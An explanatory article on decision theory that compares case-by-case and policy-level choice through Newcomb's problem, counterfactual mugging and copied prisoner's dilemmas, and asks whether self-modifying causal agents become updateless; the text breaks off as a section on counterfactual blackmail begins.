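# Do agents that decide case by case become policy-level agents once they can bind or rewrite themselves?

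## Choosing act by act and choosing a whole policy

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choice will lead to. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. The standard rule is to maximise expected utility. For each option, the agent lists the possible outcomes, gives each one a number for how much it wants that outcome (the utility), multiplies that number by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. It then chooses the option with the highest total.

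The rule leaves open what counts as an option. An agent can apply it to single acts, when it acts and using everything it knows by then, or to complete plans, before it has learned any particulars. The two approaches usually give the same answer. They differ when somebody else can foresee how the agent will choose, and an agent that decides case by case will then often wish it had bound itself beforehand. Philosophers, economists and AI safety researchers have asked what becomes of such an agent once it can bind itself or rewrite its decision procedure.

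### When the two ways of choosing agree

An *act* is one thing an agent does at one time, such as taking an umbrella. An *observation* is what the agent learns before it acts, such as the sight of dark clouds. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make, such as taking the umbrella under dark clouds and leaving it at home under a clear sky. Even on a clear day, the agent's policy includes what it would do under dark clouds. This matters because other people can react to parts of a policy that the agent never uses.

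A *per-situation agent* observes first, then picks the act with the best expected result given everything it knows by then. A *policy-level agent* evaluates whole policies and follows the best one, whatever it observes.

A fruit grower hears a forecast each evening and can cover the crop or leave it open. The forecast is frost on 30% of evenings and mild weather on 70%. On a frost evening, the crop is worth $60 if covered and $10 if open. On a mild evening, it is worth $80 if covered, since covering takes labour, and $100 if open. A grower who decides case by case compares $60 with $10 after hearing "frost" and covers the crop. After hearing "mild", the grower compares $80 with $100 and leaves it open. A grower who chooses a whole policy, which sets an action for each forecast, has four to compare.

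| Policy | Frost (30%) | Mild (70%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cover | 0.3 × $60 = $18 | 0.7 × $80 = $56 | $74 |
| Cover on frost only | 0.3 × $60 = $18 | 0.7 × $100 = $70 | $88 |
| Cover on mild only | 0.3 × $10 = $3 | 0.7 × $80 = $56 | $59 |
| Never cover | 0.3 × $10 = $3 | 0.7 × $100 = $70 | $73 |

The best policy consists of exactly the acts that the case-by-case grower picks. The reason is visible in the general formula. Write π for a policy, o for an observation, P(o) for its probability and π(o) for the act that the policy assigns to it. Then

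value of π = sum over all o of P(o) × (value of π(o), given o).

Each term contains only one of the policy's acts. Changing the act for frost changes only the frost term, so the sum is largest when each term is largest. The argument works only if the probability of each observation is the same under every policy and the value of an act, given the observation, does not depend on the policy.

Where those conditions hold, deciding case by case also takes far less computation. With ten possible observations and two acts, the per-situation agent makes at most ten comparisons, while a full search over policies covers 1,024 of them. The gap widens quickly when observations arrive in sequence. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research), gives a rough count of the policies in this case as the number of acts raised to a power that grows exponentially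 with the number of steps. Two acts, two possible observations and only five steps give more than two billion policies.

### What a predictor changes

The same post describes a bank that uses a brain scanner to lend only to people who would predictably repay. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a borrower ends up $400 ahead if she repays the loan, $1,500 ahead if she keeps the money, and no better off if she gets no loan. No court will pursue her if she doesn't repay, and the scanner reads her correctly 95% of the time.

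Once she has the money, a per-situation borrower compares $1,500 for keeping it with $400 for repaying, so she keeps it. But the bank has scanned her, and a borrower who would keep the money gets a loan only 5% of the time, so that policy is worth 0.05 × $1,500 = $75. The policy of repaying is worth 0.95 × $400 = $380. The best policy is therefore to repay, even though keeping the money is the best act given the observation "I have the loan." The formula now uses P(o given π) instead of P(o) because her choice about what to do with a loan affects how likely she is to have one.

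A predictor can also change the acts' payoffs without changing the observations. Either way, the per-situation agent chooses the best act in each situation but ignores a link between its policy and the world.

Such links occur outside thought experiments. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of self-driving cars whose style human drivers learn to anticipate and recommendation systems whose users adapt to the system's known behaviour. In the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error, the environment is fixed and independent of the learner's policy.

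### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). An agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A being whose predictions about the agent's choices are almost certainly correct has already predicted what the agent will do, and it has put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted one-boxing. The agent knows all this.

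| | Being predicted one-boxing | Being predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the view that an agent should judge an act by what the act would cause. The choice cannot change what is already in the box, so a causal decision theorist assigns some probability q to the million being there and uses the same q for both acts. Taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000, which simplifies to q × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever q is.

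*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the view that an agent should judge an act by how good the news of having done it would be. Here the probability of the million depends on the act, because the act is evidence about the prediction. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, work out the case of a predictor with 75% accuracy, for which the figures are $750,000 and $251,000. With these prizes, EDT favors one-boxing at any accuracy above 50.05%.

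The two theories usually agree, since most acts that are evidence of a good outcome are evidence because they help cause it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a student decides not to study because he reasons that the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. Causal and evidential theorists both object that he has ignored how studying makes passing more likely. They disagree about cases such as the prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, which has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Each of two isolated prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both stay silent than if both betray. Each also knows that the other thinks exactly as he does. Staying silent is therefore strong evidence that the twin stays silent too, but it doesn't cause him to, so an evidential theorist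 stays silent and a causal theorist betrays.

Philosophers have not settled the matter. In a 2020 survey of the profession 39% chose both boxes and 31% chose one.

Evidential theorists are not policy-level agents, even though they one-box. An evidential theorist who has received the bank's loan already knows that she passed the scan, so keeping the money gives her no further evidence about the bank's decision. She would rather learn that she is $1,500 ahead than $400 ahead, so she keeps it, as the causal theorist does. Both first take in what they have observed and then look for the best act.

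*Updateless decision theory* (UDT) drops that step. Under UDT, an agent should respond to an observation in the way its prior, meaning its probabilities before any observation, rates best. An updateless borrower repays because, judged from before the scan, repaying was the better response to "I have the loan". She uses the fact that she has the loan to find which part of her plan applies, but not to exclude the branches in which the bank turned her down.

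In UDT1.0, the older version of UDT, the agent considers only its present act and chooses the one with the highest expected utility under its prior. Suppose a predictor shows the agent a red or a blue card. It pays $100 if the agent would press the left button for both colours, $10 if it would press the right button for both, and nothing if it would mix them. An agent that assumes it would press right on blue expects $10 from pressing right on red and nothing from pressing left, so it settles for $10. Only an agent that compares complete policies is sure to find the $100. UDT1.1, the corrected version, makes this comparison and so is a policy-level agent in the full sense. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes the algorithm as computing the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, selecting the best mapping, and returning the output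 it assigns to the input the agent actually receives.

### Binding oneself in advance

A *precommitment* is a step taken now that fixes or constrains a later act. The economist Thomas Schelling made the idea part of bargaining theory. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling 1956) describes a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The seller knows this and can hold out for, say, $19,000, since the buyer would rather pay that than lose the house. But suppose the buyer first makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and will forfeit $5,000 if he does. Any price above $16,000 would then cost him more than $21,000 in all, so he would do better to walk away. The seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. The buyer gains by making his own options worse, but only because the seller responds to what he will do. The seller has to see the bet, and the buyer must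 have no way out of it. Schelling notes that the seller might pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer.

Robert Strotz, also an economist, came to precommitment from a different problem. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), he studied people who value a pleasure less the further off it is and who, as time passes, abandon plans that once looked best to them. Suppose that someone gives full weight to today's pleasures, half weight to tomorrow's and 40% weight to those of the day after. Offered 10 units of pleasure tomorrow or 15 the day after, she values them today at 5 and 6 and plans to wait. When tomorrow comes, she values them at 10 and 7.5 and takes the 10. Strotz showed that a person can be sure of avoiding such reversals only by discounting at a constant rate. Anyone else who foresees the reversal can either remove the option to switch later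 or choose the best plan among those she will actually keep.

Strotz took his epigraph from the *Odyssey*, where Ulysses has himself tied to the mast before his ship passes the Sirens because he expects their song to change what he wants. The preferences of Strotz's saver will also change tomorrow, when she will weigh the same two days differently. If such conflicts were the only reason to precommit, precommitment would always be a defence against one's future self.

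In Newcomb's problem the agent's preferences never change. Suppose she is a causal decision theorist, the being scans her on Tuesday with 99% accuracy, and she chooses on Wednesday. On Monday she can still affect what the scan will find. If she binds herself to one-boxing, she expects $990,000. If she doesn't, she expects to take both boxes and get $11,000. By her own causal reasoning, she should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,000 to bind herself. If she reaches Wednesday unbound, the same reasoning favors taking both boxes for the extra $1,000. She need not have learned anything unexpected on Tuesday; her reasoning now favors two-boxing because her choice can no longer affect the scan.

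Decision theorists call the earlier standpoint *ex ante*, meaning before the agent makes the relevant observation, or before it enters the problem at all. The choice of standpoint can matter a great deal to a causal theorist. Cooper and colleagues point out that if the predictor based its prediction on the agent's DNA at birth, CDT would still favour two-boxing at every moment after the agent's birth. When they call one-boxing the best policy *ex ante*, they mean best in the evidential sense.

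The buyer's bet changes one incentive in one sale. An agent with access to its own workings could go further. *Self-modification* is a change an agent makes to its own decision procedure, such as a program editing its code so that it will take one box from then on. Building a successor to take over also counts. A program trained by reward might have a strong incentive to modify itself. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* that a common type of learner, which estimates the value of each action, can settle on a policy only if it is "ratifiable", meaning that every act it prescribes is the best one given that the agent has that policy. One-boxing is not ratifiable, because if the agent reliably one-boxes, the million is almost certainly in the box, and taking both boxes would pay $1,000 more.

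A per-situation agent thus has reasons, by its own standards, to make itself act against those standards later. It is an open question whether son-of-CDT, the procedure that a causal decision theorist would choose to turn itself into, would be a policy-level agent in every problem or only in those where the predictor examines the agent after the change. Tiling theorems address the further question of which decision procedures an agent would have no motive to replace.

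## The view that self-modification leads to policy-level choice

The argument for expecting case-by-case agents to become policy-level agents relies only on the way they already choose. A causal decision theorist can keep her theory and only has to apply it in advance, to the question of how she will act later.

1. Committing is itself an act. An agent signs a contract or edits her code at a particular time, and a causal decision theorist judges such an act as she judges every other, by what it would cause.
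2. A commitment causes more than the later act that it fixes. If somebody examines the agent after she has bound herself, the commitment also affects what that person finds, and so how that person treats her.
3. The agent therefore ranks possible commitments by their ex ante value. She considers every situation in which she might find herself, with the probability that each commitment would give it.
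4. If she can commit to anything at all, every policy is among her options. Her ranking is then the comparison that a policy-level agent makes, and she binds herself to the policy at the top.

A bank scans a borrower before deciding whether to lend to her. Once she has the money, she keeps it, but the day before the scan she prefers committing to repay, worth $380, to staying as she is, worth $75. She follows the same per-situation rule on both days. It gives the policy-level answer on the earlier day because she doesn't yet know whether the bank will lend, and her choice settles what she will do if it does.

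*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, generalises the point to any theory X that tells agents to take in their observations before choosing. According to X, an agent should commit at the earliest opportunity to the policy that looks best at that time. The post calls the resulting agent "Son of X", of which son-of-CDT is one example.

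Step 4 requires an agent with a great deal of power to modify itself. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) presents a formal model of such an agent. Each action in the model has two parts, an outward act and the policy that the agent will use at the next step. An agent that wants to stay as it is chooses its current policy again. If only one policy is available, the model describes an ordinary agent that cannot change itself. The paper acknowledges that the model overestimates the ability to self-modify, since it lets the agent make any change at any time. People who bind themselves through legal agreements or savings accounts have far fewer options.

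### Transparent Newcomb

In the *transparent Newcomb problem*, an agent can see into two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million, and is empty otherwise. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, analyse a version in which the predictor is right 99% of the time.

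Causal and evidential theorists alike take both boxes here. The evidential theorist can already see whether the million is there, so her choice gives her no further evidence about it.

An agent who thinks about the problem before the prediction has four policies to compare.

| If the million is there | If it is not | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 |
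| Leave the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 |
| Take both | Take the $1,000 | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 |
| Take both | Leave the $1,000 | 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $10,010 |

An unbound causal or evidential agent will follow the policy worth $11,000. If she can bind herself to leave the $1,000 when she sees the million, her expected winnings rise to $990,010, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,010 for the commitment. MacDermott and colleagues give the same two totals, but in calculating the lower one they mistakenly count the agent's winnings as $1,000,000 when the predictor errs. An agent who takes both boxes would then get $1,001,000, and using $1,000,000 instead would make the total $10,990.

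The best commitment only fixes what the agent does when she sees a full box, and leaves her free to take the $1,000 if the other box is empty. With these prizes, the commitment raises her expected winnings whenever the predictor's accuracy is above about 50.03%, so the predictor doesn't need to be nearly perfect.

MacDermott and colleagues have the prediction depend on the agent's *decision rule*, which says what she would do on each observation, rather than on the act she performs. This avoids a contradiction. If the predictor had to foresee only whether she will take one box, she could make any prediction wrong by adopting the rule of taking both boxes if the million is there and only one if it is not. A prediction of one-boxing would fill the box and lead her to take both, while a prediction of two-boxing would leave it empty and lead her to take one. Making the prediction depend on the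 decision rule also fits the argument for self-modification well, because a commitment alters that rule.

### Choosing a rule and setting the observation aside

A causal agent would have to change her reasoning in two ways to do as well as the committed agent without having committed. MacDermott and colleagues show this with *mechanised causal graphs*, which are diagrams of cause and effect with an added node for the rule behind each decision. In the graph for transparent Newcomb, one arrow runs from the agent's rule to the prediction, and another runs from the prediction to her decision, because she sees the prediction's result before she chooses. Both the prediction and the decision affect her winnings.

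Write D for the decision, D̃ for the rule that produces it, U for utility and *do* for setting a variable from outside. A causal decision theorist picks the act d with the highest value of

E[U | do(D = d), what she has observed].

The updateless version of CDT picks the rule d̃ with the highest value of

E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)].

The second formula replaces the act in the first with a rule and leaves out the observation. The agent's choice changes only if both changes are made. Suppose she sees the million and compares rules, but still takes it as given that the million is there. The rule of leaving the $1,000 then yields $1,000,000 and the rule of taking it yields $1,001,000, so she still takes both boxes. Suppose instead that she sets aside what she sees but compares single acts. Her act has no effect on the prediction, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever probability she gives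 to the million. The prediction varies with her choice only if she compares rules *and* leaves out the observation. The rule of leaving the $1,000 is then worth $990,010, and the rule of taking it is worth $11,000.

An agent who commits ahead of time makes both changes automatically. She has to choose a rule because she does not yet know what she will see, and she has no observation to take into account. This is why ordinary causal reasoning can lead to updateless behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues also note that an agent who acts as she would ideally have committed to act gets the same results without any opportunity to commit.

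### Counterfactual mugging

In transparent Newcomb, the agent who keeps her commitment nearly always leaves with a million dollars, but in counterfactual mugging, keeping it loses her $10 half the time. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes a being called Omega that predicts people perfectly and tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega gives her $100 if it predicts that she would have paid on heads.

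Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0, so an agent who can commit at that point commits to paying. Once she has seen heads, paying costs her $10 and brings her nothing, so a causal or evidential agent who has not bound herself refuses, while an updateless agent still pays.

In transparent Newcomb, as with the bank, the agent's policy affects how likely she is to make a certain observation. Here it doesn't, because Omega's coin lands heads half the time whatever her policy is. Her policy instead changes the payoff on tails, which depends on whether she would pay on heads. So when a committed agent hands over the $10, she knows that she gets nothing for it in the world she is in. Anyone who accepts the argument for binding oneself has to accept losing $10 half the time in exchange for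 getting $100 the other half.

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, set the original stakes at $100 and $10,000, so a policy of paying is worth $4,950 in expectation before the coin is tossed. He suggests that the agent could commit to paying by signing a contract with a third party under which she forfeits $1,000 if she refuses Omega. Even a case-by-case reasoner would then rather lose the $100. In his story, however, the agent hears about the game only after the coin has landed, when it is too late to sign such a contract.

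The value of the commitment also depends on whom the agent expects to meet. One reader of Nesov's post invented an opposite being, "No-mega", that rewards people who would have refused Omega. Another reader worked out when committing to pay Omega still makes sense. If the reward is ten times the payment, as in Demski and colleagues' version, the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega must be below 9/29, or about 31%. The best policy in step 3 is therefore the one that is best according to the agent's beliefs when she binds herself.

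### Yudkowsky's argument from 2010

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010) gives an early argument that self-modification leads away from causal decision theory. He proposes a theory under which an agent treats her decision as the output of an abstract computation, on which other things in the world, such as a predictor's model of her, may also depend. He claims that a causal or evidential agent who can modify herself will choose to imitate an agent who follows this theory "on a large class of problems".

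Yudkowsky begins with a patched version of the causal agent's algorithm, identical except that it takes one box in Newcomb's problem. A causal agent who expects to face that problem prefers the patched version, for the same reason that she would pay to bind herself before the scan. He calls an agent *reflectively inconsistent* when she wishes she had a different decision algorithm. He does not say that she will stop at the patch, since she might prefer a third algorithm to it.

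He then introduces two characters. Gloria considers each type of decision she might be disposed to make, works out how an agent with that disposition would fare, and makes the decision whose type fares best. Reena is a causal agent who always keeps her resolutions. If Reena learns that a Newcomb-like problem is coming, but not which one, she cannot resolve on a particular act, so she resolves to do whatever Gloria would do. If such problems might come without warning, she makes the same resolution for all of them. Gloria already behaves as Reena does in problems where only an agent's acts matter, so this general resolution makes Reena decide as Gloria does in every problem. Reena also need not search through every policy in advance, because she can adopt a procedure for finding the right act when the time comes.

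A similar argument applies to evidential theorists. In a case that Yudkowsky calls Newcomb's Soda, a trial gives each person one of two sodas at random. People who drink the first develop an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and receive $1,000,000 after the trial. People who drink the second develop an unconscious desire for vanilla and receive nothing. After drinking, each person chooses an ice cream, and anyone who chooses vanilla gets $1,000. Of the people who choose each flavour, 90% drank the matching soda. An evidential agent who decides after drinking values chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000, so she chooses chocolate. Before she drinks, committing to a flavour is no evidence about which soda she will get. Vanilla is then worth $501,000 and chocolate $500,000, so she would commit to vanilla. Causal and evidential agents choose differently in this case and in Newcomb's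 problem if they decide at the time of choice, but they would make the same commitments in advance.

Yudkowsky limits the claim in several ways. An agent might value her way of reasoning too highly to change it for any prize. In some problems, the payoff also depends on the algorithm itself. He imagines a superintelligence that will kill the agent's daughter unless she picks a box by alphabetical order, without weighing the consequences. A sensible agent would rewrite herself to comply, but that doesn't show that alphabetical order is a good way to make decisions. He therefore confines the argument to *decision-determined* problems, in which the outcome depends on what the agent decides or would decide, not on how she decides. Gloria must also know how the problem works.

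His definition of this class lets the outcome depend only on decisions that the agent definitely faces at some point. Omega's payment on tails depends on a choice that the agent faces only on heads, and in transparent Newcomb an agent who would take both boxes will probably never see the million. Read strictly, the definition excludes both cases, so the 2010 argument alone does not show that a causal agent would come to choose whole policies. She would do so only if her commitments also covered observations that she may never make, as they do in the argument at the start of this section. Yudkowsky also remarks that he had never seen a formal framework for comparing the expected utility of abstract decision algorithms, and he could show the inconsistency only in particular problems.

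### From wanting a commitment to acting without one

The argument so far is a prediction about how a per-situation agent would modify herself. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) also uses it as a criticism of her theory. Functional decision theory, the successor to timeless decision theory, tells an agent to choose the output of her decision function that would have the best results, given that an accurate predictor's model of her will produce the same output.

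They observe that causal and evidential agents with enough notice would both commit to one-boxing in transparent Newcomb. If it is rational to make that commitment, they argue, it must also be rational to behave predictably as though one had made it. A predictor responds to what the agent will do, whether a contract or her own reasoning leads her to do it. Commitments also take foresight and may cost money. The same paper discusses Derek Parfit's hitchhiker case, in which a driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy finds the agent dying in the desert. He will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival, and she has no way to bind herself to pay. Functional decision theorists pay when they arrive, so they get the ride.

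Yudkowsky and Soares also express this point as a requirement that the correct decision theory endorse its own use. CDT fails this requirement because an agent following it would, given the chance, stop using it in future dilemmas but keep using it in any Newcomblike problem already under way. They give CDT credit for revealing its own flaws, but do not think a theory with such flaws can be the right account of rational choice.

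The test needs the same restriction as Yudkowsky's earlier argument. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a "mind police" case in which Omega destroys any agent that it judges to be using decision theory X. Whatever X is, agents using it would do better to abandon it before Omega arrives, so no theory endorses its own use in every possible world. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Newcomb's predictor, unlike the mind police, is fair because it responds only to the predicted choice, not the method behind it. If they are right, CDT's failure to endorse itself is more telling than any theory's failure under the mind police.

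The weakest part of the case is still the step from predicting that agents will bind themselves to criticizing case-by-case choice. A causal theorist can agree that she would bind herself on Monday but deny that this gives her any reason to act as if bound on Wednesday. Yudkowsky and Soares name the philosophers James Joyce and Simon Burgess as accepting this position, and DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, sees no independent reason to judge the later self's success from the earlier self's point of view. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that the precommitment argument gets its force from the fact that agents who follow their theory end up with more of what they want. The forum post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* more modestly interprets following the earlier plan as a way of cooperating with one's past self, not a discovery about rational choice.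 The prediction about self-modification holds under any of these views, since it requires only an agent who cares about results and can bind herself in time.

### When the commitment has to come

To be in time, the agent must commit before the prediction, or at least before the examination of her on which it is based, and before she observes what would change her mind. In transparent Newcomb, an agent who has seen the million is too late on both counts, because the box is full only if the predictor has already acted.

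In counterfactual mugging, it can be too late to gain from a commitment even though no prediction has been made. Suppose that Omega examines people only when the coin lands tails. An agent who has seen heads then knows that Omega has not predicted her choice, but a commitment to pay would still be worthless to her, since it could earn money only on tails. By causal reasoning, committing is worth $45 before she sees the coin and −$10 after she sees heads.

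Reena must also have thought of the problem, or of some general rule that covers it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the agent's earlier self can foresee every situation. Reena's general resolution means she need not foresee each problem in detail, but she still can't act before she exists or before she has the power to change herself. If a blackmailer bases his threats on a copy of her original code, as in a case in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015), no resolution she makes later can change what he reads.

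## The view that the change covers only what the modification can still cause

Several writers accept that a causal agent would rewrite itself but think the rewritten agent would still take both boxes in some versions of Newcomb's problem. A modification made today can affect what a predictor's scan finds tomorrow, but not what a scan found last week. A causal agent therefore has no reason to change how it responds to last week's scan. The rewritten agent, Son-of-CDT, would then act like a policy-level agent toward predictions the modification can still influence, and like an ordinary causal agent toward the rest.

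Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, give the fullest published treatment of this view in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. They ask whether programmers could leave the choice of decision theory to an AI system, since a capable system would have reasons to improve how it decides. They agree that a self-modifying causal agent would remove many of its faults, but argue that it would keep others and resist some attempts to fix them.

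### Why a causal agent's target drifts

To compare its options, an agent needs preferences and a way to work out what would happen if it took each option. It will take only one, so it has to imagine the others, and each imagined case is called a *counterfactual*. Soares and Fallenstein call the combination of an agent's preferences and its way of constructing counterfactuals its *optimization target*. Two agents with the same preferences can have different optimization targets, and so make different choices.

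A causal agent constructs a counterfactual from a model of what causes what. It cuts the links between its act and the act's usual causes, sets the act directly, and works out the effects. Everything the act does not affect keeps the probability it had before.

What an act can affect depends on when the agent performs it. In the Newcomb case with a scan on Tuesday, the agent on Monday treats the scan's result as depending on its choice, but on Wednesday it treats the result as fixed. Its optimization target has therefore changed, although its preferences have not. The amount it would pay on Monday to bind itself reflects how much it values preventing this change.

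### The copied prisoner's dilemma

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the drift with a program that cares only about its own payoff and has to play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

At time t = 1, the agent can modify itself. At t = 2, somebody copies it. At t = 3, the agent and the copy can each modify themselves, and at t = 4 they play.

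At t = 1 there is only one program, and it will be copied after any modification it makes to itself. If it stays as it is, it and its copy will both defect and it will get 1. If it modifies itself to cooperate, the copy will inherit the change and it will get 2. The modification causes the copy to cooperate, so a causal agent modifies itself.

Suppose the agent didn't modify itself at t = 1 and considers the same change at t = 3. The copy is now a separate program that the agent can't affect. Let p be the probability that the copy will cooperate. If the agent modifies itself to cooperate, it expects 2p. If it doesn't, it expects 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, which is 1 more whatever p is. So it doesn't modify itself. The copy reasons the same way, and each gets 1.

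The agent wanted the same thing at both times, and it knew at t = 1 that somebody would copy it. The only difference is which events it counts as effects of its choice. Soares and Fallenstein consider the refusal at t = 3 a mistake, because two identical deterministic programs in identical situations must do the same thing. The agent's calculation relies on the outcomes worth 3 and 0, which will never occur. The copy doesn't have to be perfect. Against an opponent that matches the agent's act 90% of the time, an agent that cooperates can expect 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and one that defects can expect 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2.

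In *Can you control the past?*, Carlsmith (2021) reaches the same conclusion about a version in which each copy can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself. He finds the argument for cooperating equally good before and after the copying. If he is right, an agent that was convinced by the argument would not need to rush to modify itself before t = 2.

Soares and Fallenstein agree with CDT that an outside programmer who can rewrite one of the two programs after the copying should make it defect, because his edit leaves the other program as it was. At t = 3, a causal agent treats its own modification the way it would treat the programmer's edit. But the agent reaches its decision by running a program that its copy is also running, whereas the programmer's decision has no counterpart in the other room. Causal theorists accept this but deny that it matters, because the agent's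 decision still does not cause the copy's.

### What the agent turns itself into

At t = 1, adding an instruction to cooperate would not be enough if the agent otherwise kept reasoning as before. At t = 3 it could delete the instruction, and by its counterfactuals at that time, doing so would be worth an extra 1. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* gives a similar example with an outside commitment. Before the predictor Omega arrives, a causal agent might pay $100 for an assistant who will threaten to shoot it unless it leaves the smaller box behind. If it later had an unexpected chance to send the assistant away, it would pay another $100 to do so, even if it believed that Omega had foreseen this and left the other box empty.

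A lasting modification therefore has to change how the agent will judge any later modification. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a causal agent at time t should turn itself into an agent that always, from then on, does what would have been best according to the causal counterfactual constructed at t. In the notation used earlier for transparent Newcomb, with D̃ₜ for the rule that the agent installs at t, the successor follows the rule d̃ with the highest value of

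E[U | do(D̃ₜ = d̃), what the agent knew at t].

In this calculation, scans and copies of the successor made after t vary with the rule, because installing the rule helps to cause them. Everything that happened before t keeps the probability the agent gave it at t. The successor uses its later observations to determine which part of the rule to apply, not to rank the rules again.

Such an agent does well in every Newcomblike problem that begins after t and badly in every one that began earlier. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) finds the same division among agents that act repeatedly and can sign a contract that would make one-boxing the better choice. A causal agent signs only if it can do so before the prediction. The paper also proves that a causal agent that sets all its remaining acts at once is equivalent to one that sets only its next act. Choosing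 a longer plan therefore makes no difference by itself, because the agent has to choose early enough for the plan to influence the prediction.

### Where the line falls

Arbital's rule of thumb is that if a CDT agent gains the power to rewrite itself at 7am, son-of-CDT follows "LDT about correlations formed after 7am, CDT about correlations formed before 7am." *Logical decision theory* (LDT) is Arbital's term for the family of theories that includes timeless and functional decision theory.

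| Link to the agent | Before 7am | After 7am |
|---|---|---|
| Omega scans the agent for a Newcomb problem | Takes both boxes | Takes one box |
| Somebody clones the agent for a prisoner's dilemma | Defects | Cooperates |

This difference does not depend on the accuracy of the prediction, because Omega allows for the modification and knows which program it will meet at 9am, whether it scans the agent at 6am or at 8am. Similarly, a clone made at 6am will gain the same power at 7am and turn itself into the same kind of agent. The two will then defect against each other, although their decision procedures are still identical.

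Yudkowsky considered an AI that started up on July 11, 2018 and followed causal decision theory. He concluded that it would turn itself into an agent that uses a non-causal theory for Newcomblike problems determined by causal interaction with it after that date, and otherwise behaves like a causal decision theorist. He thought the agent's wants at different times would still conflict, and that the change only lets the self that exists at one moment prevail over all the others.

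The line stays at the time of the first self-modification, even if the agent modifies itself again. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, any agent that a son-of-CDT agent goes on to build will treat the same moment as special. This follows from the rule in the previous section. Suppose the agent rewrote itself at 7am, Omega scanned it at 10am, and at noon it considers moving the line to noon. It still evaluates the change by the counterfactual from 7am, in which the 10am scan depends on its rule. Moving the line would make it take both boxes and, if Omega is right 99% of the time, reduce its expected winnings from $990,000 to $11,000. Moving the line back to 6am would also look like a mistake, because by the 7am counterfactual the agent would only give up $1,000 in problems where the scan came between 6am and 7am.

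This limits what Reena, the causal agent in Yudkowsky's 2010 argument, can achieve by resolving to act as Gloria would in every Newcomb-like problem. A reader of Carlsmith's post imagined two convinced causal theorists, Alice and Bob, who make a similar resolution. In conversation, they decide to commit themselves in advance to good behaviour in the whole class of Newcomblike problems, and after some mathematics they arrive at something like MIRI's theories without ever doubting CDT. Another reader, dxu, replied that their new theory would still ignore correlations that existed before the conversation. Alice and Bob would take one box if Omega had examined them after they worked out their theory, but both boxes if it had examined them earlier, even if it had foreseen the whole conversation.

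In a comment, Nesov explains why the damage is permanent. He suggests thinking of a causal agent as not caring about events outside its future, as well as being unable to control them. The agent may be glad to learn that last week's scan went well, but in its calculations the scan adds the same amount to every option, so the agent will not give up anything for a better result. As time passes, more events drop out of its comparisons. Self-modification prevents further loss but does not restore what the agent has already lost, because by the time it modifies itself, the agent no longer has any reason to give anything up to get it back.

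### Counterfactual blackmail

In the examples so far, the agent loses a prize or a point in a game because of its cut-off. Soares and Fallenstein argue that other people could also exploit the cut-off. They begin with a case they call *counterfactual blackmail*, which self-modification can solve.

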